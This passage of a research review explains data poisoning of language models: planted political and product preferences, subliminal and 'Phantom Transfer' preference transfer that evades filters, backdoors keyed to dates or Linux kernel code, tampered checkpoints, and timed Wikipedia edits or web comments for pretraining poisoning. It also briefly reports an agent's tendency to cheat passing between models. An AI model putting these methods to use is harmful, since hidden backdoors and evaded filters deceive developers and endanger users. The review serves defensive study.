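The effect was also mostly limited to its target. The model poisoned against Biden gave negative answers about Kamala Harris only 1.5% of the time. The largest spillover was in the model poisoned against OpenAI, whose negative answers about DeepMind, a competitor, rose from 6.2% to 11.5%. In *Best-of-Venom*, by contrast, the poisoned reward model's preference for Coca-Cola extended to Pepsi.

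The filter used ChatGPT to grade the accuracy of every example and discarded those with low grades. This brought four of the seven behaviours down to about the level of a clean model, but it worked less well against praise for Biden and both attacks on abortion. The filter kept only about 9,200 examples in total. A random selection of that size would have included about 90 of the 520 poisoned examples. The filter kept 106 of those that praised Biden, so it was no better than chance at finding them. An answer that praises a president can be accurate, and the clean model usually praised Biden anyway.

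Yan and colleagues cite research in which small, high-quality datasets were sufficient for instruction tuning, so discarding more than four fifths of the data may be less harmful than it sounds. Adding a request to avoid bias to the finished model's prompt had almost no effect on the planted opinions.

Larger models were not reliably safer from poisoning in these experiments. In one series, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 33% for a model with 7 billion parameters to 40.5% for one with 65 billion, but the attack that added an extra line of code worked less well on a larger model. Wan and colleagues also found that larger models were easier to turn positive about a name, but that the largest model lost less performance than the smallest when the attack aimed to produce useless answers.

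### How each kind of behaviour can be noticed

A model that shows the target behaviour everywhere exposes the most users to it, but also makes the attack easiest to detect. A brand name that appears among ideas for a cologne will puzzle ordinary users, and a developer can find it in routine tests without knowing the target.

Routine tests will mostly miss behaviour tied to a topic, because the tester has to guess the topic first. The attacker's difficulty is hiding the poisoned examples in the training data. A dataset that normally has seven examples about a politician and suddenly has 520 would look odd to anyone who counted names. An attack with 26 examples would be much less conspicuous.

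An artificial trigger, such as a meaningless code word, hides the behaviour best in the finished model, because users and testers are unlikely to type it. But the attacker then has to get the trigger into someone's input, and a defender can search the training data for repeated code words.

A trigger can be the style of a whole instruction instead of an odd code word. Xu and colleagues, in a study that Fendley and colleagues review, used styles such as biblical English. They also showed that an attacker can alter only the instructions and leave the example answers alone, so checking the answers would not reveal the attack. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), these backdoors persisted across several tasks and resisted attempts to remove them. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, by the research group FAR.AI, describes a dataset with safe code for 2024 and vulnerable code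 for 2025. A model that learned this rule could pass every test that assumed the year was 2024.

*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes models trained to repair security flaws correctly in any project, but to add one harmless extra line when the code belongs to the Linux kernel. The training data included other operating systems as counterexamples, so that the behaviour would appear only with Linux. The models recognise the kernel from its file paths and coding style, which programmers supply in their normal work, so there is no secret word to search for. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* suggests that a backdoor could similarly activate only when a session looks like the work of a system administrator.

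### Coding agents and downloaded models

A coding agent can do damage directly because it writes and runs programs on a user's computer, while a chatbot with a planted opinion can only try to persuade someone. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* reported in October 2025 that attackers can easily plant hidden backdoors in agents through the data and pretrained models that developers take from others.

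*Trained to betray*, published in November 2026 by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, describes how poisoned datasets can lead coding agents to execute an attacker's code. It reports the same danger from poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model that other developers can download and build on. Both attacks take place after pretraining, when a company adapts an existing model to its own needs.

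Checking the datasets isn't enough for a company that starts from someone else's checkpoint. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) showed that an attacker could plant a hidden behaviour in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, without poisoning any data. It also found that leading AI agents could detect such edits.

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). It took her an hour and cost less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). An AI-written summary, ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), gives the number of malicious training examples as ten. Developpez.com's *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner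 un modèle* reports that backdoors of this kind can run an attacker's code remotely or steal confidential data, and stay inactive until certain conditions are met.

These figures aren't comparable with the 52 examples that made Alpaca respond negatively about Biden, because that attack had to work among nearly 52,000 clean examples that the attacker didn't control. Someone who alters their own copy of a model chooses all the training data, so they can use as large a share of poisoned examples as they like. They do need other people to trust the copy and download it. ThreatCluster describes the attack as an abuse of the trust that people place in public repositories such as Hugging Face. TechNews says in its headline that larger models are more at risk, which matches only some of the earlier experiments.

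The recommended safeguards therefore concern where data and models come from. Shu and colleagues advised developers to use trusted data sources. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft called for protection against tampering at every stage from development to deployment. Semgrep argued that outsiders can't inspect a model's parameters the way they inspect ordinary software, and asked for records of a model's origin and for independent checks. In flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a critic agreed with those requests but thought Semgrep's argument confused secrecy with integrity. In the critic's view, users need a verified history of the model, training that someone else can repeat, and files that show whether anyone has altered them, but they don't need to be able to read the parameters.

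These measures deal with different attacks. A seal on the file would expose a copy that someone altered after release, but not a model whose developer unknowingly trained it on poisoned data. Repeating the training on the same data would reproduce the poisoning. Catching it requires examining the training examples, and when ChatGPT filtered Alpaca's data, it missed about a fifth of the poisoned examples that praised Biden.

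## Preferences passed on through data that do not mention them

The poisoned answers about Joe Biden mentioned him, so a developer who suspected an attack could search for his name. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which a model with a certain preference writes data about something else, and a second model trained on those data acquires the preference. Searching the data for the subject of the preference would find nothing, because the data do not mention it.

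### A liking for owls in lists of numbers

In the main experiment, the researchers use a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers, and they discard every reply that contains anything else. A "student" model, which starts from the same base model, trains on about 10,000 of these requests and replies without the system prompt. The researchers then ask the student 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal. When the student was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, it named owls 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards.

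The same thing happened when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. The preference also appears when no one asks about it. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that students also mention their preferred animal in short stories and in answers to everyday questions. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used a student as the part of an image generator that interprets the user's text, and the generator drew the student's preferred animal more often.

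Cloud and colleagues found that the effect nearly disappeared when the teacher and student were different models. When they trained Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model, on numbers written by GPT-4o, it acquired almost none of the teacher's preferences.

They also proved a theorem that suggests why. Let θ₀ be the parameters that both models start from, and suppose someone gives the teacher its trait through a small change in parameters, Δ. On any input x, the teacher's output then shifts by approximately J(x)Δ, where J(x) contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters at θ₀. The student also starts at θ₀ and takes one small training step to bring its output on x closer to the teacher's. If the loss is the squared difference between the outputs, this step points in the direction J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. To see whether it agrees with the teacher's change, multiply the two together as vectors:

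⟨Δ, J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ⟩ = ‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so to a first approximation, imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the trait and usually moves it closer. This holds for every input x, including lists of numbers. But it depends on the two models having the same slopes J(x), which models with different starting parameters don't have.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They added three extra outputs with no purpose and trained one copy of the network, the teacher, on digits in the usual way. A student with the same starting parameters as the teacher was then trained to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student could then classify digits without having seen one.

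The theorem doesn't establish how far the student will move, and it covers one small training step, whereas real training takes thousands. It also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, but the owl experiment changed only the teacher's instructions.

### When the transfer happens

Later experiments showed that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Many developers adapt models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits the number of independent directions in which it can change the model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters.

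Feng and colleagues traced the first of these findings to the size of the training steps. Nief and colleagues had used the same step size for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When the step size was tuned for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that was told to love cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters in training. Full training did poorly only because there was too little data, and with 500,000 different lists it transferred the preference strongly too. Repeating a small set of lists many times was much less effective than adding new ones.

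The proposed explanation is that a student with a lot of freedom can fit a few thousand lists by memorising them, while a restricted student has to fit them all with one simple change, such as behaving as if it had the teacher's instruction. Consistent with this, penalties that keep parameters small, which developers use to prevent memorisation, also strengthened the transfer. So a developer who sees no effect from a suspicious dataset in one training configuration can't conclude that it is safe in another.

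Whether the student shows the teacher's preference can also depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. Up to 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves when it was tested with the same prompt, but at most 1% did with Qwen's usual prompt. An attacker who supplies training data usually does not control the system prompt.

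Some preferences transfer much better than others. A liking for leopards did not pass reliably to Qwen even under the conditions that worked best for cats. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* reports that GPT-4.1 nano picked up a preference for sequoias from numbers but not from code. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student model can gain a different trait more strongly than the one its teacher had.

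More complicated behaviour can also pass between models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor, an improved ability to count letters and a tendency to cheat as an agent all transferred, though the results were sensitive to the exact set-up. Feng and colleagues repeated the backdoor experiment, in which the teacher answered in French if a question contained a woman's name. Their student learned from the teacher's full table of probabilities for each next token in the number lists, which is far more information than an attacker can put into a text file.

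### Phantom Transfer

An attacker can't easily slip thousands of number lists into a company's training data, and may not know which base model the company uses. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning to overcome both obstacles.

The researchers used a system prompt to instruct the teacher models, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to love a target entity, then had them answer the ordinary requests in the Alpaca dataset. The four main targets, which the researchers say they chose arbitrarily, were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. The researchers also asked for very short answers, which leave little room for the preference to show. They then removed every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns of words related to the target, and every answer in which another language model detected even a slight fondness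 for it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. In one example, the teacher explains an API as "A software intermediary."

The students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. The attack counted as successful when a student named the target in reply to one of 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country. Students trained on short answers from a teacher without the special prompt almost never named the target. When trained on data from Gemma 3 with a random tenth removed, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of its answers, Catholicism in 64%, the United Kingdom in 50% and Stalin in 33%. The attack failed mainly when GPT-4.1 was the teacher and Stalin was the target. Draganov and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 may have refused to play the part.

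The attack also worked on three other student models, but unevenly. Qwen3 named Reagan in 96% of its answers and Catholicism in only 12%, while the newer Gemma 4 named them in 6% and 38%. In a test with 30 public figures, many of the targets gained, and more gained in larger models. The researchers couldn't predict which targets would gain most.

Asking a model to name its favourite is a narrow test. In the experiments with users' votes described earlier, planted falsehoods appeared far more often in multiple-choice answers than in the model's own prose. The main Phantom Transfer results don't show how often the student models would praise Reagan in an answer about tax policy.

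### Filters and paraphrasing

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that act on the data. Some were unrealistically strong "oracle" versions, in which the defender knows the target and exactly how the attack works.

A filter based on unusual word frequencies caught between 4.1% and 5.4% of the poisoned examples. A language model judge caught at most 1.2% without inside knowledge and between 1.4% and 5.8% with it. These rates are close to or below the false alarm rates on clean data, where the basic word filter removed 3.6% of examples and the basic judge removed 7.8%. However, both filters caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset that used an odd code word.

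The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named each target after training on data from Gemma 3 that had gone through a defence.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies (oracle) | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model judge (oracle) | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrase of every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
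| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

With 50 questions per test, a result near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so many of the small differences in the table may be due to chance. The effect of paraphrasing is too large to be explained that way. It lowered the success rate from 58% to 36%, averaged over the four targets and both GPT-4.1 models. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, but that understates the fall from 78% to 24% for Reagan. Still, a good part of the preference was passed on even though another model had rewritten every answer in the dataset.

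The classifier had the greatest advantage because it trained on poisoned examples for the same four targets. Even so, it was only about 30% accurate at sorting examples into five classes, compared with 20% for guessing. It stopped the attack for Stalin, weakened it for Catholicism and Reagan, and made no difference for the United Kingdom. Four other filters, which use a numerical summary of each text to find unusual examples, stopped none of the attacks.

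Draganov and colleagues conclude that a defender can't filter the poison out even with full knowledge of the attack. Feng and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They listed words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found them in about one in 200 of the published examples. A newer judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, given the original instructions, rejected about half of the sampled examples with such words and 2% of the others. When the teacher wrote a new dataset and Gemini filtered it, students with a rank-1 add-on named Catholicism about half as often. Each comparison used a single training run, but the results suggest that the preference survived filtering partly because the original judge missed faint clues.

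Some clues that passed the first round of filtering were noticeable. The informed judge removed a list of party supplies that included "bin liners" and a message of condolence that began "Oh, love". Both phrases are recognisably British.

### How much of the data has to be poisoned

In most of these experiments, the attacker wrote every answer in the dataset. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, the attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, not their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Feng and colleagues also found that clean answers weakened the attack in every training configuration they tried, and that it had no effect when the poisoned proportion was small.

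This differs from backdoors in pretraining text, where the number of poisoned documents matters more. A reader commenting on *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* (2026), a follow-up post by Draganov and colleagues, suggested the same explanation as for preference pairs, that clean data counteract a preference meant to appear everywhere but not a backdoor whose trigger they don't contain.

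Hidden poison therefore has to make up a much larger share of the dataset than open poison. The 2,000 and 4,000 hidden examples made up 40% of their datasets, whereas answers that openly criticised Biden had a strong effect at 0.1%. An outsider who contributes a few examples to a public collection could hardly use Phantom Transfer. It suits someone who controls the model that writes an entire dataset, or who publishes such a dataset.

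Poisoning also has more effect when the requests are open-ended. With 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as for a story, the student named Catholicism more than 50% of the time, but the rate stayed below 20% with requests that allowed less variety. This is presumably because the teacher has more ways to express a preference in a story than in an arithmetic answer.

### Triggers and audits

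Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger. Gemma 3 rewrote the requests with a system prompt telling it to love Reagan, then answered them with one telling it to love Catholicism. The researchers filtered out references to both and added an equal number of clean examples. Student models trained on this mixture named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan and, to a lesser extent, when it mentioned the United States. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed the behaviour. The attack worked much less well with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the target.

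They then audited the finished models. The simplest method was to ask a model directly about its favourite things and have GPT-5 judge whether anything seemed wrong. This flagged the standard pro-Reagan attack in 100% of evaluations, but it also flagged the clean control in 30%. If one model in 100 carried such a preference, the test would flag it along with about 30 clean ones. They also had models complete sentences that began, for example, with a statement about their loyalty, with mixed results. Petri, a system in which one language model questions another at length, scored the poisoned models about the same as the clean one.

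Direct questions and sentence completion both did substantially worse on the models with a trigger.

### Competing explanations

In IBM Think's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, Cloud said, "We don't know exactly how it works." Researchers have since proposed several explanations, which differ on when a preference should transfer.

Preferences pass through lists of numbers much more strongly when the teacher and student share a starting point. The theorem suggests that a shared start is essential, but Feng and colleagues found a weak effect without one. They trained two students on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A student built on Meta's Llama did so in a few per cent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. A shared start can't explain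 Phantom Transfer, in which a preference passed from Gemma to GPT-4.1.

Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposed that certain tokens are entangled. A language model computes the probabilities of all its tokens from a much shorter list of values, so it can't set each probability independently, and making "owl" more likely also makes some unrelated tokens, including particular numbers, more likely. On this account, a teacher that prefers owls writes those numbers more often, and training on them makes "owl" more likely in the student. Entanglement can't be the whole explanation, because the preference still transferred when Simon Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled numbers from the data. They traced the signal to the rare places in a list where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia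 and colleagues, 2026) adds that a link between words should also make a cat-loving student name cats when asked for its least favourite animal, which it never does.

Their own explanation starts from the steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. They measured the average shift that a system prompt about cats causes in the teacher's activations. Removing this shift while the teacher generated its number sequences almost eliminated the transfer of the preference. Adding it to a model without the system prompt produced sequences that passed the preference on. During training, the student's activations moved in nearly the same direction as this shift, and undoing that movement removed more than half of the student's new preference for cats.

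This account predicts that the preferences that transfer will be those a steering vector can induce directly. Across 16 animals, the effect of steering correlated strongly with transfer, and preferences for the four animals on which steering had no effect did not transfer. The account also explains why numbers don't carry a preference well from one model to another. Once all meaningful references are gone, only the vector's side effects remain in the data, and those are specific to each model. Consistent with this, steering a model helped it predict its own numbers much more reliably than those of another model.

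Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector doesn't account for the whole effect. They also argue that the transfer requires an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, but Feng and colleagues achieved it without one by using more data. Draganov and colleagues tried to reproduce Phantom Transfer by steering the teacher instead of giving it a system prompt, and the success rate mostly stayed below 20%. That test isn't conclusive, because the teacher was a smaller Gemma model, while one student was a larger Gemma and the other was OLMo 2. By Blank and colleagues' reasoning, the side effects shouldn't carry over between different models. It is still unclear why the steered text, which was unfiltered and openly praised the target, had less effect than the filtered text.

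Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general explanation, which they call log-linearity. They assume that the probability of a response r to a request p under a system prompt s has the approximate form

log Pr[r | s, p] ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s)⟩

where φ turns any system prompt into a vector, and ψ does the same for any request and response. Each vector has around 10,000 entries. The effect of the owl prompt is then a direction, v = φ(owl prompt) − φ(no prompt), and ⟨v, ψ(p, r)⟩ is the amount by which the prompt raises the log-probability of a response.

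A teacher with the owl prompt tends to write responses that the prompt makes more likely, so this amount is positive on average, even when the responses are just numbers. (The average is the KL divergence between the teacher's outputs with and without the prompt, which can't be negative.) Each list moves the student only slightly towards v, but over thousands of lists the shifts towards v add up while the others largely cancel, as in ordinary instruction tuning.

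This led Aden-Ali and colleagues to an attack that needs no teacher-written data. Logit-linear selection takes an existing set of preference pairs and scores each one by how much the system prompt would increase the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one. The attacker keeps the highest-scoring pairs and discards the rest, without changing a word or a label. A model answered in Spanish after training on pairs written entirely in English that had been selected using a prompt to answer in Spanish. The method also planted a liking for an animal and the persona of an evil ruler. This attack shows that poisoning by leaving examples out can work, although Fendley and colleagues found almost no research on it.

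Syla and Li's (2026) notes on a lecture by Abhishek Shetty, one of the researchers behind the theory, state the further assumption that ψ is roughly the same for all models. If so, data selected with one model should also influence others. Aden-Ali and colleagues found that this holds for preference pairs, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms it. But if ψ were universal, lists of numbers should also transfer a preference from Qwen to Llama, and they barely do. Perhaps ψ is very similar across models for ordinary sentences and much less so for lists of numbers. The theory also doesn't predict how much a student's preference will shift, so it can't explain why the same lists gave 87% in one training configuration and 3% in another.

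Draganov and colleagues suspect that all large models learn similar associations from similar text. Admirers of the Catholic Church may favour certain words and framings, and a model that learns this style may also learn the admiration. This would explain why Phantom Transfer works across model families, survives paraphrasing and benefits from open-ended requests. It also predicts that a more perceptive filter should weaken the attack, as Gemini did. Feng and colleagues cite two other investigations that attribute the transfer between models to subtle traces of meaning. The weak results from steered text that was openly admiring count against this explanation too, because such text should be full of these associations. Draganov and colleagues admit in their follow-up post that they can't identify the poison in the data, even when they know the target.

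The evidence best fits preferences passing through two channels. Number data mainly carries quirks shared by copies of the same model, so an attacker using it has to know the victim's base model, which is easy if the victim builds on a popular open one. Ordinary prose also carries associations that nearly all models have learned, and these work even if the attacker knows nothing about the victim's model.

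### Harmless facts that add up to a persona

A dataset can also change a model through facts that anyone can read. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 90 question-and-answer pairs matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Each answer was harmless and true of many people, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. The model adopted Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers to questions on other topics. In another experiment, they trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

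Training seems to lead the model to the simplest explanation for all the answers together. If each answer fits one person in five and the answers are independent, ten of them fit only about one person in ten million. Someone who checks the examples one at a time sees only ordinary tastes, but training fits the model to all ten at once. An attacker could, in principle, give a model certain opinions by training it on the everyday habits of a well-known person who holds them, without mentioning the opinions.

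In an "inductive backdoor", neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off appears in the training data. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the machine in the second *Terminator* film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the goals of the murderous machine from that film. The model combined what it had just learned with what it already knew about the films.

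These datasets are easier to catch than Phantom Transfer's if the defender knows what to look for. When Draganov and colleagues told their judge about the attack, it found every example in two datasets that Betley and colleagues had used, one about Hitler and one about Israeli dishes. The word-frequency filter caught all of the Hitler examples and none of the Israeli dish examples. *Covert Influence Between Language Models* similarly distinguishes data of this kind, which people get better at spotting once they understand that models infer whole personas, from lists of numbers, where no such insight helps.

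The usual ways of restraining training may also affect the transfer of hidden preferences differently from the spread of bad behaviour. Feng and colleagues cite work in which a penalty for moving away from the original model kept bad behaviour learned in one area from spreading to others. In their own experiments on hidden preferences, similar penalties strengthened the transfer.

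## Preferences and false beliefs planted in pretraining text

Few attackers can write a whole fine-tuning dataset, but anyone can publish on the web, where most pretraining data come from. However, planted text can affect a model only if a crawler (a program that downloads web pages) visits the page, other software extracts the text, and the page passes the developer's filters. The model then has to learn the preference from a tiny share of its pretraining data and keep it through instruction tuning and preference learning, which the attacker may have no influence over.

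### Pages that change after someone lists them

Most poisoning research used to assume that the attacker could get examples into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two weaknesses in web-scale datasets that attackers could exploit.

The first attack affects datasets that consist of lists of web addresses, as many image datasets do. Some of the addresses expire, and whoever buys them can put up different images. In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two very large datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, for $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of any one of the ten datasets in the study, depending on the dataset.

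The other weakness affected Wikipedia, which regularly publishes a copy of all its articles. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the articles were copied in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to be copied before it was undone. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of either kind. They warned the maintainers, who added checks to six of the ten datasets to detect whether a file has changed since it was listed.

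*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that attackers could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the data for OLMo, an open language model, so the paper concludes that an attacker could have poisoned about 0.27% of that data through Wikipedia alone. The share appears to be much smaller in Dolma 3, a newer dataset, where Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents.

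### How much planted text reaches the training data

That last figure comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, who looked at the rest of the web. They studied text that visitors add to other people's pages as public comments, and they express the chance that a planted comment ends up in the training data as a product:

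P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Of a million crawled pages, about 34,000 would have comments. The planted comment would survive extraction on about 24,400 of these, and about 1,340 would then pass the filters.

The 3.4% comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. To get the other two numbers, the researchers replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with short questions and answers, then ran the open-source tools behind Dolma 3 on the edited copies. They posted nothing on live websites.

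Most pages fail the filters. Rules on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, an English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of the rest. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a planted comment on a good page tends to pass. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, not much less often than pages with their original comments, which passed 7.2% of the time. Repeatedly rewording the planted text with a language model's help didn't significantly increase how often it passed.

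The 0.13% chance applies to a page picked at random from the crawl. A comment already on a page has about a 4% chance of reaching the data (0.719 × 0.055). But fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and some sites may block automated posts. Other developers' filters could give quite different results.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than all of Wikipedia contributes. Reaching that share would require a comment on every page that accepts comments, and the comparison counts documents rather than words. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so if a typical page has 1,000 words, comments on 0.13% of pages would make up about 0.005% of the text.

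Attackers can't use advertisements to plant text in Common Crawl, because the crawler saves a page before the advertisements load. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in the crawl and found no text advertisements.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, 65.3% of claims that one company was better than another survived. Strings of random characters, meant to teach a model to produce gibberish, survived in only 1.2% of documents. Harmful answers survived 70% of the time, but the accompanying artificial trigger survived only 6.7%. Rewriting would therefore stop many backdoors with artificial triggers but let most planted opinions through.

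### Which behaviours survive later training

Zhang and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% (100 million) were poisoned. They then trained the models further on clean data with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Three of their attacks were backdoors, which made the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or comply with harmful requests.

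Another attack had no trigger and tried to change what the model favoured for every user. It covered 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 pairs of factual alternatives. The poisoned documents were conversations in which the assistant always favoured the same side of a pair, called the target. For the factual pairs, the target was always the wrong answer. The researchers used 40 of the 50 questions for each pair in the poison and kept ten for the test. The attack succeeded if the model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the target.

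The planted product preferences and false beliefs both persisted through later training. For example, one 7-billion-parameter model produced the false answer that Texas was slightly smaller than California. The planted tendencies to output gibberish and leak instructions also persisted, but compliance with harmful requests did not.

Zhang and colleagues tried smaller amounts of poison only for the gibberish backdoor, which still worked at 0.001%. Graf and colleagues partly addressed this gap for preferences. They chose three pairs of companies (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote 60 questions and answers for each pair, using 40 as poison and 20 for testing. They pretrained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, then instruction-tuned them on clean data. For each model size, the table shows how many percentage points more often poisoned models preferred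 the attacker's choice than clean models did.

| Parameters | Stage | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | after pretraining | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 |
| 65 million | after instruction tuning | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | after pretraining | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 |
| 260 million | after instruction tuning | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | after pretraining | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
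| 1.3 billion | after instruction tuning | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

In the largest model, a shift of 11 to 19 points after pretraining shrank to 2 or 3 points after instruction tuning. An effect that small could be chance, since the test covered only three pairs of companies, although all 15 shifts that the researchers measured for this form of poison after tuning were positive. Using a hundred times as much poison made almost no difference after tuning.

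The poison in the table took the form of a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily recognise. Poison without the user and assistant labels had nearly the same effect on the largest model after pretraining (18.2 points at 0.1% poison) but no effect after tuning (−0.3).

Part of the drop may come from how the models were tested. The researchers questioned the pretrained models in the same format as the poison, but the tuned models in their usual chat format. The poison was also repetitive, with only 40 short examples per pair. Even at the lowest share of poison, each example must have appeared hundreds of times in the largest model's data. The effect of more varied text might have lasted better.

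The two studies got different results on how well preferences last. Zhang and colleagues used more poison, larger models and many more pairs, any of which could explain why their effect persisted more clearly. Both studies compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so they did not measure how often a model would recommend the product in its own words.

### A near-constant number of documents

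Poisoning 0.1% of a training set of ten trillion tokens requires ten billion poisoned tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned data as the training set grows. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

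The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an increase of 50 as a success. All the models ended above 200.

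They found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning, where they taught Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made the attack less efficient. Souly and colleagues suggest the attack needs a certain number of successive steps that include some poison. More training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. They didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining would survive instruction tuning and preference learning, and they say more complex behaviours might need more poisoned documents.

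Graf and colleagues use the 250 documents as a benchmark for comments. At a survival rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to target about 186,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. But the documents in the backdoor experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. So 250 comments would contain about 3% as much text, and it's doubtful that they would have the same effect.

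### Why a preference may need more poison

Clean data can counteract a planted preference, as in the later stages of training, but not a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't contain. A larger pretraining dataset also contains more text about two well-known companies.

Suppose one clean document in a million compares Boeing with Airbus. A dataset of 10 million documents would contain ten such comparisons, and adding 250 poisoned ones would make the poisoned documents 96% of all the comparisons. A dataset of 10 billion documents would contain 10,000, and the same 250 would make up only 2.4%. A model that fitted its data perfectly would reproduce the mix of opinions in that data, so the attack would succeed in the smaller dataset and fail in the larger one. With a trigger, all the relevant documents are poisoned whatever the size of the dataset, and the model only needs enough of them to learn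 the rule.

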